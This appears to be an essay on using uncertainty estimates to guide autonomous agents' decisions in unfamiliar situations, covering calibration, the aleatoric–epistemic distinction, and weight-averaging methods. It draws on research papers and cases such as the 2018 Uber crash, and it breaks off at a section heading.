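# Uncertainty Estimates as a Basis for Autonomous Decisions in Unfamiliar Situations

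## The choice an uncertain agent faces

An autonomous agent is a system that acts without a person approving each step, such as a warehouse robot, a self-driving car, or a language model that books flights and edits databases. Its designers train and test it on a limited range of situations, and it will eventually encounter one outside that range. Researchers in uncertainty quantification, a branch of machine learning, try to estimate how likely a system's predictions are to be wrong. Many researchers hope that an agent can use these estimates to decide what to do, acting when its uncertainty is low and asking, waiting or stopping when it is high.

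Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe the goal as systems that "know what they don't know", useful where they perform well and harmless where they do not. Researchers are already applying this idea to language-model agents. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) lists published methods in which high uncertainty triggers a search, a check, a request for help or a handover to a stronger model. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes a progression from agents that only abstain, to agents that look for the cause of their uncertainty, to agents that learn when a clarifying question is worth asking.

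Road traffic provides the clearest cases. Waymo issued two safety recalls in November 2026, days after California barred its robotaxis from freeways. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes and the other concerned manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Both situations are familiar to human drivers, but they suspend rules that apply on almost every other mile of road.

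### The decision problem

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, reduces the agent's predicament to a few ingredients. There is a state *s*, the fact that matters and that the agent cannot see. There is an observation *o*, which is whatever the sensors deliver. The agent chooses an action *a* from a fixed set, and each pair of state and action has a loss ℓ(*s*, *a*), a number for how bad the outcome is. (Simeone works with utilities, which are losses with the sign reversed.) Last comes the forecast *p*(*s* | *o*), the probability of each state given the observation. The expected loss of an action is its loss in each state, weighted by the forecast:

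$$L(a \mid o) = \sum_s p(s \mid o)\,\ell(s,a)$$

A risk-neutral agent wants the lowest average loss over everything it will meet. Write π(*o*) for the action it takes on observing *o*. Its average loss is then

$$\sum_o p(o)\,L(\pi(o) \mid o)$$

The action chosen at one observation affects only that observation's term in this sum, so the agent can minimise the total by taking the action with the lowest expected loss at each observation. That expected loss depends on the observation only through the forecast, so two camera images that yield the same forecast call for the same action. The agent gains nothing by randomising, since the expected loss of a mixture of actions lies between the lowest and highest expected losses of those actions.

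If avoiding the worst outcomes matters more than doing well on average, an agent needs a different rule, such as minimising value at risk or conditional value at risk, which both measure losses at the bad end of the range. The agent can also be allowed to abstain or hand the decision to someone else. Simeone offers two ways to set the loss for that option, either as a fixed penalty or as whatever loss the person or system that takes over incurs.

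All of this assumes that the forecast is correct. The agent in practice has an estimate, and the trouble starts there.

### A bag or something solid

A car's cameras pick up an object in the lane ahead. It is either an empty bag or something solid, and the car can continue or brake.

| | Empty bag | Solid object |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 100 |
| Brake | 2 | 2 |

If the object is solid with probability *p*, continuing has an expected loss of 100*p* and braking has a loss of 2, so continuing is better only if *p* is below 2%. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model, in which a precaution is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds the loss from taking it divided by the loss it prevents.

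With a threshold as low as 2%, a small error in the estimate can lead to the wrong choice. If the true probability is 2.5% and the car estimates 1.5%, the estimate is off by only one percentage point, but the car fails to brake when it should. A much larger error, such as an estimate of 40% when the true probability is 70%, does no damage because both figures are above the threshold and the car brakes either way.

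Underestimating the danger can also lead to a far larger loss than overestimating it. A car that overestimates the danger brakes for a bag and loses 2 at most. If the true probability is 10% but the car estimates 1%, it continues at an expected loss of 10, when braking would have lost only 2. This is the basic case for leaning towards caution, but only in moderation, since a car that brakes for every bag loses 2 each time and may be of little use.

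A similar case occurred in March 2018, when a test car running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman crossing a street outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the car's radar detected her about six seconds before impact. For the next five seconds the software alternated between "vehicle", "bike" and "unknown object". It assumed she was moving along the neighbouring lane when it labelled her a vehicle or bike, and standing still when it labelled her an unknown object. It could not label anyone a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, so the true state was missing from its list, and a forecast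 can only divide probability among the states on its list.

That system also penalised needless braking. The Standard's *Software behind self-driving Uber crash didn't recognize jaywalkers* reports that when the software determined, about 1.2 seconds before impact, that a collision was imminent, it suppressed extreme braking and steering to avoid erratic behaviour. Some penalty for needless braking is reasonable, but designers have to choose its size relative to that of a collision before the car meets the object, because that ratio sets the threshold.

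### When a forecast deserves trust

The car never learns the true probability for one particular object. It finds out, at best, that the thing was a bag or was solid. So the usual test of a forecast concerns groups of cases. A forecaster is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies: among all the objects to which it assigns a 30% chance of being solid, 30% are solid. In symbols, with *p̂* for the stated probability,

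$$\Pr(\text{solid} \mid \hat{p} = v) = v \quad \text{for every value } v \text{ that the forecaster states}$$

Calibration makes it safe, on average, to act on an imperfect forecast as though it were the truth. Among all objects with a stated probability *v* of being solid, a fraction *v* are solid, so the average loss from continuing is 100*v*, which is what the car would calculate. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) splits the benefit into two guarantees. "No surprises" means that the agent's average loss matches what it expected. "No regrets" means that no other way of turning the same forecasts into actions would have done better on average. Both hold for every loss function, so a car with heavier brakes or more fragile passengers could use the same forecaster. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) also prove the converse, that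 if acting on a forecast at face value is optimal for every possible decision task, the forecaster must be calibrated.

The guarantee applies to the total loss over many objects and doesn't extend to the next object. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) makes this explicit with a version for finite sets of events, in which calibration means that the stated probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. If the car meets 1,000 objects, each with a stated probability of 1%, then ten are solid. Continuing every time gives a total loss of 1,000, and braking every time gives 2,000. Continuing has the lower total loss, but the car hits ten solid objects, and the forecasts don't identify which ten. Höltgen's condition is also stricter than overall calibration, because the probabilities must add up to the number of events within each group of cases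 that share the same losses. If hitting concrete is worse than hitting a crate, a forecaster that is right about solid objects overall but too low for concrete blocks will mislead the car about its total loss.

Calibration is also easy to achieve, which makes it a weak sign of quality. If 1% of all objects in the road are solid, a forecaster that ignores the cameras and assigns every object a 1% probability of being solid is perfectly calibrated. The car always continues, and its expected loss over 1,000 objects is 1,000. A second forecaster uses the cameras to sort the objects, assigning 0.1% to 900 of them and 9.1% to the other 100. These probabilities also average 1%, and this forecaster can be perfectly calibrated too. But the car now continues past the 900, for an expected loss of 90, and brakes for the 100, for a loss of 200. The total falls from 1,000 to 290 entirely because the second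 forecaster is more *informative*. A forecaster that was always right would reduce it to 20.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) points out that on earlier calibration measures, a forecaster who always states the base rate gets an error as low as an honest forecaster's, or lower. A developer who reports only a small calibration error has therefore given little evidence that its system forecasts honestly.

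Researchers mostly report three numbers. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between the probabilities a system states and how often the predicted events occur, usually calculated after sorting the forecasts into bins. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, so it penalises both miscalibration and uninformative forecasts. *AUROC* measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. It is the share of pairs, each made of one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the system was more confident of the correct one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guesswork scores 0.5. The base-rate forecaster has an ECE of zero and, if ties count as half, an AUROC of 0.5.

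In real systems, too, calibration can improve without ranking, leaving an agent that knows roughly how often it fails but can't tell which tasks it failed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 language models as agents on two benchmarks and asked each agent after every task how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Ranking generally improved on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, but it did not noticeably improve on GAIA, a set of open-ended assistant tasks, and got worse there in some of the newest models.

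Another defect of ECE is that it can change sharply when the forecasts barely change. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common inputs, one always followed by the event and the other never. A forecaster that states 50% for both has an ECE of zero. If it instead states 50.1% for the first and 49.9% for the second, both forecasts are closer to the truth, but the ECE jumps to 49.9%. Binning hides the problem but does not fix it, because the result then depends on how many bins the researcher picked.

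A small ECE still limits the damage. If the car chooses wrongly, the 2% threshold lies between its stated probability and the actual frequency, so the loss from the mistake is at most 100 times the gap between them. Averaged over many objects, the loss from trusting the forecaster is at most 100 times its ECE. An ECE of one percentage point would be excellent in most applications of machine learning, but here it allows a loss of up to 1 per object, half the loss from braking. That could cancel much of the benefit of using the forecasts.

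Whether a forecaster helps depends on the decision, and general scores can hide this. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) compared a conventional weather model with a machine-learning one on simulated choices about protecting crops from frost. Fifteen days ahead, the two models had similar scores on standard measures. For hardy crops, which die only in severe cold, the machine-learning model led to costs up to 15% lower. For sensitive crops, it led to costs up to 11% higher. Raeth and Ludwig invented the cost functions, so the percentages don't describe real farmers' costs, but it is hard to dismiss the finding that the better model depended on how much cold the crop could survive. They explain that accuracy matters most near the point where protecting the crop costs the same as leaving it unprotected, and an overall score may give that point little weight.

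### Five premises

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it encounters in use. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco that must drive on snowy roads during a Boston winter.

Calibration depends on both the forecaster and the population of cases, so a shift in the population can destroy it even if the forecaster doesn't change. If the car moves to a district where 5% of the objects are solid, the base-rate forecaster still forecasts 1% and the car still continues, but its average loss is now 5, compared with 2 for braking. The change can't be detected from the forecast alone. More data from the new district would fix this, but slowly. Estimating a frequency near 2% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 800 comparable objects. In an *unfamiliar situation*, one where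 the agent's past data have little or no relevance, there may be no comparable objects to learn from.

The proposal that an agent should estimate its uncertainty and act accordingly therefore requires more than a good forecasting method. It depends on five premises, which the following sections discuss in this order.

1. **Ignorance can be measured.** The agent must be able to put a number on its epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what it does not know, as well as on its aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or noise in what it predicts.

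2. **The measure stays trustworthy in unfamiliar situations.** Rudner and Toner warn that there is no guarantee of this: a model that seems well calibrated may lose its calibration on data that differ meaningfully from its training data.

3. **A rule turns the measure into the right amount of caution.** Here the rule was "brake above 2%", which took a known table of losses and a single probability. Good prediction is not enough on its own, either. *From Uncertainty to Action* cites findings that an accurate forecast of failure does not by itself make an intervention effective.

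4. **A safer alternative is available.** Braking cost 2 because the table made it so. With a lorry close behind it might cost 15, and then the car should continue at any probability below 15%. Some situations may offer no safe action at all.

5. **The judgements hold up over many steps.** The car made one choice about one object, whereas a language-model agent may take dozens of actions, each changing what it sees next. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, tested three common uncertainty estimates on whole customer-service tasks, using two models in two domains. The AUROC for telling success from failure ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, in several cases hardly better than a coin toss.

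## Uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from ignorance

The proposal assumes that an agent can quantify its own ignorance, which requires separating ignorance from chance. Suppose the agent must predict the toss of a coin it knows is fair. Its best forecast is 50% heads. Now suppose the coin has either two heads or two tails, and the agent has no idea which. Its best forecast is still 50% heads, but looking at one side of the coin would remove the uncertainty.

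Researchers call the uncertainty about the fair coin *aleatoric*, from the Latin for dice, and the uncertainty about the trick coin *epistemic*, from the Greek for knowledge. If an agent could tell the two apart, it could follow a simple policy of accepting the odds when the uncertainty is aleatoric and gathering more information when it is epistemic.

### Splitting the entropy

The usual way of measuring the two kinds starts from *entropy*, which expresses how spread out a forecast is:

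$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

When there are two possible outcomes, a 50% forecast has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90% forecast has 0.47 bits, and a 100% forecast has 0 bits.

An agent that does not know how the world works can hold several candidate models of it. Write θ for a candidate, *q*(θ) for the weight the agent gives it, and *p*<sub>θ</sub> for its forecast. The agent's overall forecast *p̄* is the weighted average of the candidates' forecasts, and its entropy splits into two parts:

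$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\sum_\theta q(\theta)\,H(p_\theta)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the average entropy of the candidates. It is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if somebody told the agent which candidate was right. The epistemic term is the *mutual information* between the prediction and the model, which is the amount by which that news would reduce the entropy. So the equation holds by construction. The mutual information can also be written as a measure of disagreement:

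$$I(y;\theta) = \sum_\theta q(\theta)\sum_y p_\theta(y)\log_2\frac{p_\theta(y)}{\bar p(y)}$$

If every candidate makes the same forecast, each ratio is 1, each logarithm is 0, and the epistemic term vanishes.

The fair coin has only one candidate, with an entropy of 1 bit, so none of that uncertainty is epistemic. The trick coin has two candidates with equal weight. Each assigns a probability of 100% to one side, so their average entropy is 0 and the whole bit is epistemic. In an intermediate case, a third coin lands on one side 90% of the time, but the agent doesn't know which side.

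| | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trick coin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted coin, favoured side unknown | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The distinction is much older than machine learning. In *Aleatory or Epistemic? Does It Matter?* (2009), written for engineers, Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen treated the two labels as a modelling convenience. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues illustrate their view with a coin toss in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025). Most people would attribute the result to chance, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance, and much of the uncertainty in that person's model would count as epistemic.

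Machine-learning researchers widely adopted the terms after Yarin Gal's doctoral thesis in 2016 and a 2017 paper on computer vision by Alex Kendall and Gal. Kendall and Gal described epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Researchers measured it by mutual information and defined it as reducible uncertainty, and they mostly treated the measure and the definition as equivalent. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) still gives the practical advice that more data will not help if the uncertainty is mainly aleatoric, while better data or models could help if epistemic uncertainty is high.

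### How ignorant is the owner of a trick coin?

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* that researchers disagree about how much epistemic uncertainty there is even in the trick coin example. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among the candidates, it is maximal here, because one candidate always gives heads and the other always gives tails. But some researchers, including Lisa Wimmer and colleagues (2023), hold that epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the agent rules candidates out. On that view it is nearly minimal, because an agent that has narrowed every possible coin down to two has little left to learn.

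In Wimmer's view, the most ignorant agent considers every bias from 0 to 100% equally likely. We'll call its coin the mystery coin. The agent's forecast is also 50%, so its total uncertainty is 1 bit. Averaging the entropy over all possible biases gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, which leaves only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for the trick coin. The two camps therefore rank the mystery coin and the trick coin in opposite orders.

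Both camps have a valid point. After seeing one toss of the trick coin, the agent will call every later toss correctly. With the mystery coin, one toss only moves the forecast from 50% to 67%, and even an agent that had watched the coin forever would still call a quarter of the tosses wrong, averaged over the possible biases. The number of surviving candidates is a rough guide to how much work remains before the agent knows its coin, and their disagreement is a guide to how much better its next prediction would be once it did. An agent might want to know both, which takes more than one number.

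A third school described in the same review measures epistemic uncertainty by distance from the training data. Its answer for the trick coin depends on how many similar cases the agent has seen.

Researchers also disagree about the definition of aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a model can fit only straight lines to data that follow a curve. It will miss many of the points however much data it gets. Some researchers call the leftover error aleatoric because nothing can reduce it within the chosen class of models. Others call it epistemic because a model that can fit curves would remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that a practitioner who labels the error aleatoric may never try the better model.

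In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) derive many of the competing uncertainty measures from a single formula by changing the loss function. For instance, replacing the logarithmic loss behind entropy with squared error gives a variance. They conclude that the measures disagree because they are based on different losses. This explains why the measures differ, but choosing among them still requires choosing a loss.

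In practice, estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty can be hard to tell apart. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Bálint Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), who computed both kinds of estimate with a wide range of methods. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they put the test cases in almost the same order. They were also about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is meant to be the task of epistemic estimates, and at predicting disagreement among human annotators, which is meant to be the task of aleatoric ones.

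If two uncertainty estimates rank every situation alike, an agent can't use them to pick out the situations where learning would help. It is less clear what the correlation means for the concepts. The estimates could be poor approximations of two distinct quantities, which is the interpretation in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, a 2025 paper discussed below. Kirchhof and colleagues reply that the split is not clean in theory either, since the two kinds of uncertainty are not additive even in the prediction interval of a simple linear model.

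There is also reason to expect any estimator to entangle the two kinds of uncertainty, because an agent that does not know how its data arise does not know how noisy they are. Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale (2026), in their *SIPTA Summer School* lecture slides, give 36 terms of a sequence that begins 116, 304, 194, 341, 224, 654 and ask for the next number. Each number is the remainder when 237 times the previous one is divided by 971, so the next is certain to be 74. But the sequence looks random, and anyone who has not found the rule will put their uncertainty down to chance, although all of it comes from ignorance.

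### Ignorance that familiar data cannot remove

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) disputes the link between the measure and the definition, using only two coin flips and an agent that has data from the wrong place.

1. The world has two regions, 0 and 1. Before anything else happens, a fair coin flip sets a hidden bit *J* to 0 or 1.
2. In region 0, every label is a fresh fair coin flip that has nothing to do with *J*. In region 1, every label equals *J*.
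3. All of the agent's training data come from region 0. The agent must now predict a label in region 1.

The forecast has to be 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Someone who knew *J* would know the label for certain, so the aleatoric term is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. By the field's measure, the uncertainty is entirely epistemic. But data from region 0 are independent of *J*, so no amount of it changes the mutual information. A single observation from region 1 reveals *J* and reduces the mutual information to 0.

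Under a literal reading of Kendall and Gal's definition, this bit is not epistemic, because more training data cannot explain it away. If all uncertainty is either epistemic or aleatoric, the bit must be aleatoric, but the aleatoric term is 0. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition.

A self-driving car can be in the same position. Suppose region 0 is dry roads, region 1 is ice, and the hidden bit is whether the car's brakes hold on ice. If the brakes behave the same on dry roads in either case, no amount of dry-road driving can show whether they hold on ice, but one test stop on a frozen car park can.

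The construction is extreme, but Young shows that its lesson also holds in milder cases. If the labels in region 1 match *J* only 90% of the time, the uncertainty about the next label divides as it did for the weighted coin, with 0.53 bits of it epistemic. Data from region 0 still remove none of this epistemic uncertainty, while ten observations from region 1 reduce it to less than 0.01 bits. If the training data do include region 1, but only once in a million cases, more data will eventually remove the epistemic uncertainty, so the textbook definition is correct again. By Young's bound, though, at least a quarter of it remains after 780,000 cases. A real car whose fleet has encountered ice only a handful of times is in a similar situation.

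More data from familiar situations can increase the measured ignorance about unfamiliar ones. In a simulation with smooth random functions, the two candidate worlds looked identical inside the familiar range and differed outside it. As the number of familiar observations rose from 2 to 32, the mutual information for a point outside the range rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145. The increase is tiny, but it means that a falling number is not a valid test of whether a method measures ignorance.

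A simpler example from Young shows how an observation can create epistemic uncertainty where there was none. Two independent fair coin flips set *J* and the label. Knowing *J* doesn't help predict the label, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. Then a sensor reports whether the two flips match. Knowing *J* would now reveal the label, so the same bit of uncertainty has become entirely epistemic. The agent has learned something true, but its forecast is still 50% and its epistemic score has risen from 0 to 1.

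Calibration checks do not expose the problem. Averaged over the two possible values of *J*, a forecast of 50% in region 1 is exactly right, and validation data from region 0 contain no case that could contradict it. (Ensembles, the most common estimator of epistemic uncertainty, can also miss it.)

Young therefore splits uncertainty three ways:

- *Aleatoric* uncertainty would remain even if the agent knew the hidden facts.
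- *Sample-reducible* epistemic uncertainty goes away with more data from the usual source.
- *Mechanism-reducible* epistemic uncertainty goes away only with data from a different source.

In symbols, write *E* for the current mutual information, *E*<sub>same</sub> for what is left of it after unlimited data from the usual source, and *E*<sub>any</sub> for what is left after the best use of every source the agent can reach. Then

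$$E = \underbrace{(E - E_{\text{same}})}_{\text{sample-reducible}} + \underbrace{(E_{\text{same}} - E_{\text{any}})}_{\text{mechanism-reducible}} + E_{\text{any}}$$

In the two-region world, the middle term is the full bit and the other two are 0. The last term covers ignorance that no available source can remove, and in other settings it can be above 0. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (Sale, Bülte et al., 2026) describes systems in which part of the state does not affect any sensor reading. The agent stays uncertain about that part however long it watches, even though the part has a definite value.

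One can defend the definition by reading "reducible" less literally, as reducible in principle by some data or other. Chau and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty this way. On that reading the bit in region 1 is plainly epistemic, and the contradiction disappears. Young accepts this but argues that it concedes the point, since one must now specify which data, and the three-way split follows. Young adds that much of the field's practice depends on the literal reading. Some active-learning systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more samples of the usual kind. Some researchers validate a new estimator by showing that its output falls as the dataset grows, and at least one widely used estimator has a formula that builds in this decrease.

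The defence seems right as a matter of definition, and Young's theorem should not be a problem for the weaker reading. But that reading is much less useful. From it, an agent on an icy road learns only that some information would help. To act on that, the agent needs to know whether to get the information by driving another thousand miles or by finding a frozen car park.

### Uncertainty as expected loss

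Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose to drop the two labels and start from the decision. Given a forecast *p* and a loss ℓ(*s*, *a*), the agent's uncertainty is the expected loss of the best action it can take:

$$h(p) = \min_a \sum_s p(s)\,\ell(s,a)$$

This is an old idea in decision theory, and it turns familiar measures of uncertainty into special cases. Suppose the action is to name a number and the loss is the squared error, (*a* − *s*)². Write μ for the mean of *s* under the forecast. The expected loss of naming *a* is

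$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-s)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(s) + (a-\mu)^2$$

The best choice is *a* = μ, and the loss that remains is the variance. Now suppose that the action is to state a whole distribution *a*(*s*), with a loss of −log *a*(*s*), so that the agent pays heavily if it gave the true state a low probability. The expected loss is

$$-\sum_s p(s)\log a(s) = H(p) + \sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{a(s)}$$

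The last sum is never negative, and it is 0 only if *a* = *p*. So the agent does best by stating what it believes, and the loss that remains is the entropy. Someone who measures uncertainty by entropy has in effect chosen this loss, whether or not it resembles the losses the agent will face.

The loss is different for the car approaching an object that could be a bag or something solid. Braking always gives a loss of 2, while continuing gives a loss of 100 if the object is solid and none otherwise. If *p* is the probability that the object is solid, the car's uncertainty is 100*p* or 2, whichever is smaller. Suppose a second look would reveal the object for certain, in time to brake. The car would then brake only if the object was solid, so its average loss would be 2*p*. The uncertainty minus 2*p* is the most that a second look could reduce the average loss.

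| Probability of a solid object | Entropy (bits) | Loss of best action now | Average loss after a perfect look | Worth of the look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.098 |
| 2% | 0.14 | 2 | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Entropy peaks at 50%, but looking is most valuable at 2%, where entropy is only a seventh as large. At 2%, continuing and braking are about equally good choices, and looking would nearly always show that the car can continue safely. At 90%, the car will almost certainly have to brake anyway. Suppose that slowing down to look carried a penalty of 0.5. A car that looked only when its entropy exceeded, say, 0.4 bits would look at 90%, where the benefit is smaller than the penalty, and not at 2%, where it would gain most. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) report a similar mismatch in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*.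 The best possible strategies for detecting unfamiliar inputs and choosing which data to label, the two tasks researchers most often use to test epistemic scores, do not match the scores they commonly use.

The table also leaves out the distinction between chance and ignorance. Suppose that exactly half of all objects that look like this one from a hundred metres away are solid. For an image classifier, this uncertainty is aleatoric, because more training images taken from that distance can't improve on 50%. But a car can drive closer and look again. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore a poor reason to act for any agent that can get another view of the same object.

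What an agent can gain by learning depends on how it would learn. Bickford Smith and colleagues write this into the definition. For a data-gathering plan *g*, the expected reduction in uncertainty is

$$R(g) = h(p) - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[h(p')\big]$$

where *p′* is the forecast after the new data arrive. In the limit of unlimited data this splits uncertainty into a reducible and an irreducible part, but only for a given loss, a given method of learning and a given plan. Young's world is then no longer a paradox. With entropy as the measure, the plan "collect more from region 0" has a reduction of 0 and the plan "visit region 1 once" has a reduction of 1 bit. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reach much the same position from the study of language models, and define epistemic uncertainty as whatever the available experiments can reduce. They also give an example of the muddle that the old labels cause.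 Researchers in 2024 had classed the ambiguity of a user's request as aleatoric, supposedly irreducible, while proposing to reduce it by asking the user.

This approach requires the agent to predict what it would learn by simulating new data before collecting any, and the simulation can be wrong for the same reasons as the agent's forecast. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested mutual information as an estimate of how far unlimited data would reduce a model's uncertainty. They used models that were simple enough for exact computation and guaranteed to converge on the truth with enough data, yet the estimate was often far off when data were scarce. In experiments they report, mutual information was nevertheless a better criterion than total entropy for choosing which data to label. Their explanation is that the choice depends on how much the model will learn from the next observation, which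 mutual information estimates better than how much the model could ever learn. This supports using mutual information to choose data, but "the epistemic uncertainty" is too strong a name for it.

### What is left of the distinction

The dichotomy still has defenders. Yusuf Sale and three colleagues published a 2026 paper whose title calls it "meaningful and indispensable" for machine learning. According to Alamri and colleagues, they blame the known problems on the limits of current mathematical frameworks rather than on the distinction itself. Sale, Bülte and colleagues make the case most concretely for control, where an agent steers a system over time. The agent can reduce epistemic uncertainty by acting on the system, so information has value there, but nothing it does will reduce the noise. The two kinds of uncertainty therefore call for different actions. Sale, Bülte and colleagues acknowledge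 that the labels depend on the model. If a person releases a pendulum by hand, uncertainty about its starting angle is epistemic for someone trying to measure that release and aleatoric for someone modelling how people's releases vary.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Chau and colleagues propose defining epistemic uncertainty as the loss the agent would expect to avoid by learning the true probabilities before making its prediction. This is Bickford Smith's reduction in the ideal case where an oracle reveals the right model. No real agent can consult such an oracle, but the reduction in that case is an upper bound. Under the agent's own beliefs, data that inform it only about which model is right cannot be expected to reduce its loss by more. The bound is 0 for the fair coin, so the agent can stop studying it. The bound is 1 bit for the trick coin and Young's region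 1, so they are worth considering for further study, but the agent still doesn't know whether any experiment available to it would come close to that bound.

If the agent must act once, immediately, and cares only about its average loss, the distinction makes no difference. Its best action depends only on the forecast, and the fair coin and the trick coin have the same forecast. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the source of uncertainty often gets no separate treatment when a prediction has to be made regardless. (An agent that dislikes unknown odds for their own sake would still treat the coins differently.)

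Repetition changes this even if the agent learns nothing along the way. Suppose it must call ten tosses in advance and calls heads every time. It expects five mistakes with either coin, but the chance of getting all ten wrong is about one in a thousand with the fair coin and one in two with the trick coin. Sale, Bülte and colleagues describe the same effect in physical systems, where noise varies independently from moment to moment, while the error from an unknown constant keeps the same direction and so builds up. For example, a car that misjudges its braking on ice will make the same error at every junction. An agent that wants to avoid catastrophe should therefore consider which kind of uncertainty it has, even when the average loss is the same.

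When the agent can learn before acting, it should weigh the expected reduction *R*(*g*) against the time and other resources plan *g* would require. In unfamiliar situations, it should compare plans that draw on different sources of data, since more of the usual data may not help. This approach keeps the idea behind the word "epistemic", that some uncertainty is worth investigating, but accepts that a score attached to the prediction can't identify that uncertainty.

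Every term in that comparison comes from the agent's own beliefs, which is a serious weakness. A car that is wrongly certain that the object ahead is a bag has an uncertainty of 0 and expects to gain nothing from a second look. Alamri and colleagues include a separate term in their formula for the gap between the agent's average forecast and the truth, but the agent cannot compute it without knowing the truth. The agent also cannot weigh a possibility that none of its candidate models includes, just as Uber's test car could not consider a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

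## How a system estimates its own uncertainty

A trained neural network has a single setting of its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and returns one forecast for each input. The epistemic term in the entropy split measures disagreement among candidate models, so with one candidate it is always 0. If the network forecasts 50% heads, the forecast doesn't show whether the coin is fair or a trick coin.

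*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) describes ordinary training as finding the peak of a probability distribution over all possible weights and keeping only the weights at that peak. Other settings may fit the training data almost as well but make very different predictions for an unfamiliar input. Methods for estimating uncertainty either recover some of these alternatives or measure something easier instead.

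### Averaging over the weights

The Bayesian approach keeps every candidate. The designer gives each setting of the weights θ a prior probability *q*<sub>0</sub>(θ), and Bayes' rule adjusts it according to how well that setting predicts the training data:

$$q(\theta) \propto q_0(\theta)\prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Suppose there are two candidates, equally likely at first, and the training data have a probability of 3% under one and 1% under the other. Their weights become 75% and 25%. If their forecasts that a new object is solid are 10% and 90%, respectively, the weighted average is 30%. Splitting the entropy of this average gives 0.47 bits of aleatoric and 0.41 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

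Nobody can carry out this calculation for a large network, so researchers approximate it. The *Laplace approximation* fits a bell curve around the trained weights, wide in the directions where the weights can change without making the fit much worse. *Variational inference* searches a family of simple distributions for the closest match to the true distribution. *Monte Carlo dropout* needs even less computation. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step. A developer leaves dropout on at prediction time, runs the same input fifty times, and treats the fifty slightly different forecasts as candidates.

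*Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) notes that Laplace and variational approximations often cover only the region around a single solution and miss solutions elsewhere. The spread from dropout depends on how many units are switched off, which the designer chooses. Even the exact calculation only divides probability among settings of one network design. If none of those settings matches the world, the probability can still settle on the best of the wrong ones, and the epistemic term shrinks towards 0.

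Language models add practical obstacles. The Laplace approximation needs the training data, which developers rarely release, and dropout works only on a model that was trained with it. Grünefeld and colleagues propose a shortcut that needs one model and one extra computation. Write *g* for the gradient of the forecast, which records how much the forecast changes when each weight changes slightly, and Σ for the uncertainty about the weights. Then

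$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p_\theta] \approx g^\top \Sigma\, g \approx \sigma^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$$

The last step assumes that all weights are equally uncertain and vary independently. On small classification problems, where the much slower sampling methods were feasible, the resulting scores had rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.99 with the sampling estimates. A fixed model can therefore yield an epistemic score, but only by using an assumption about Σ to replace information that training discarded. Because σ is unknown, the score has no natural scale.

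### Five models, agreeing and split

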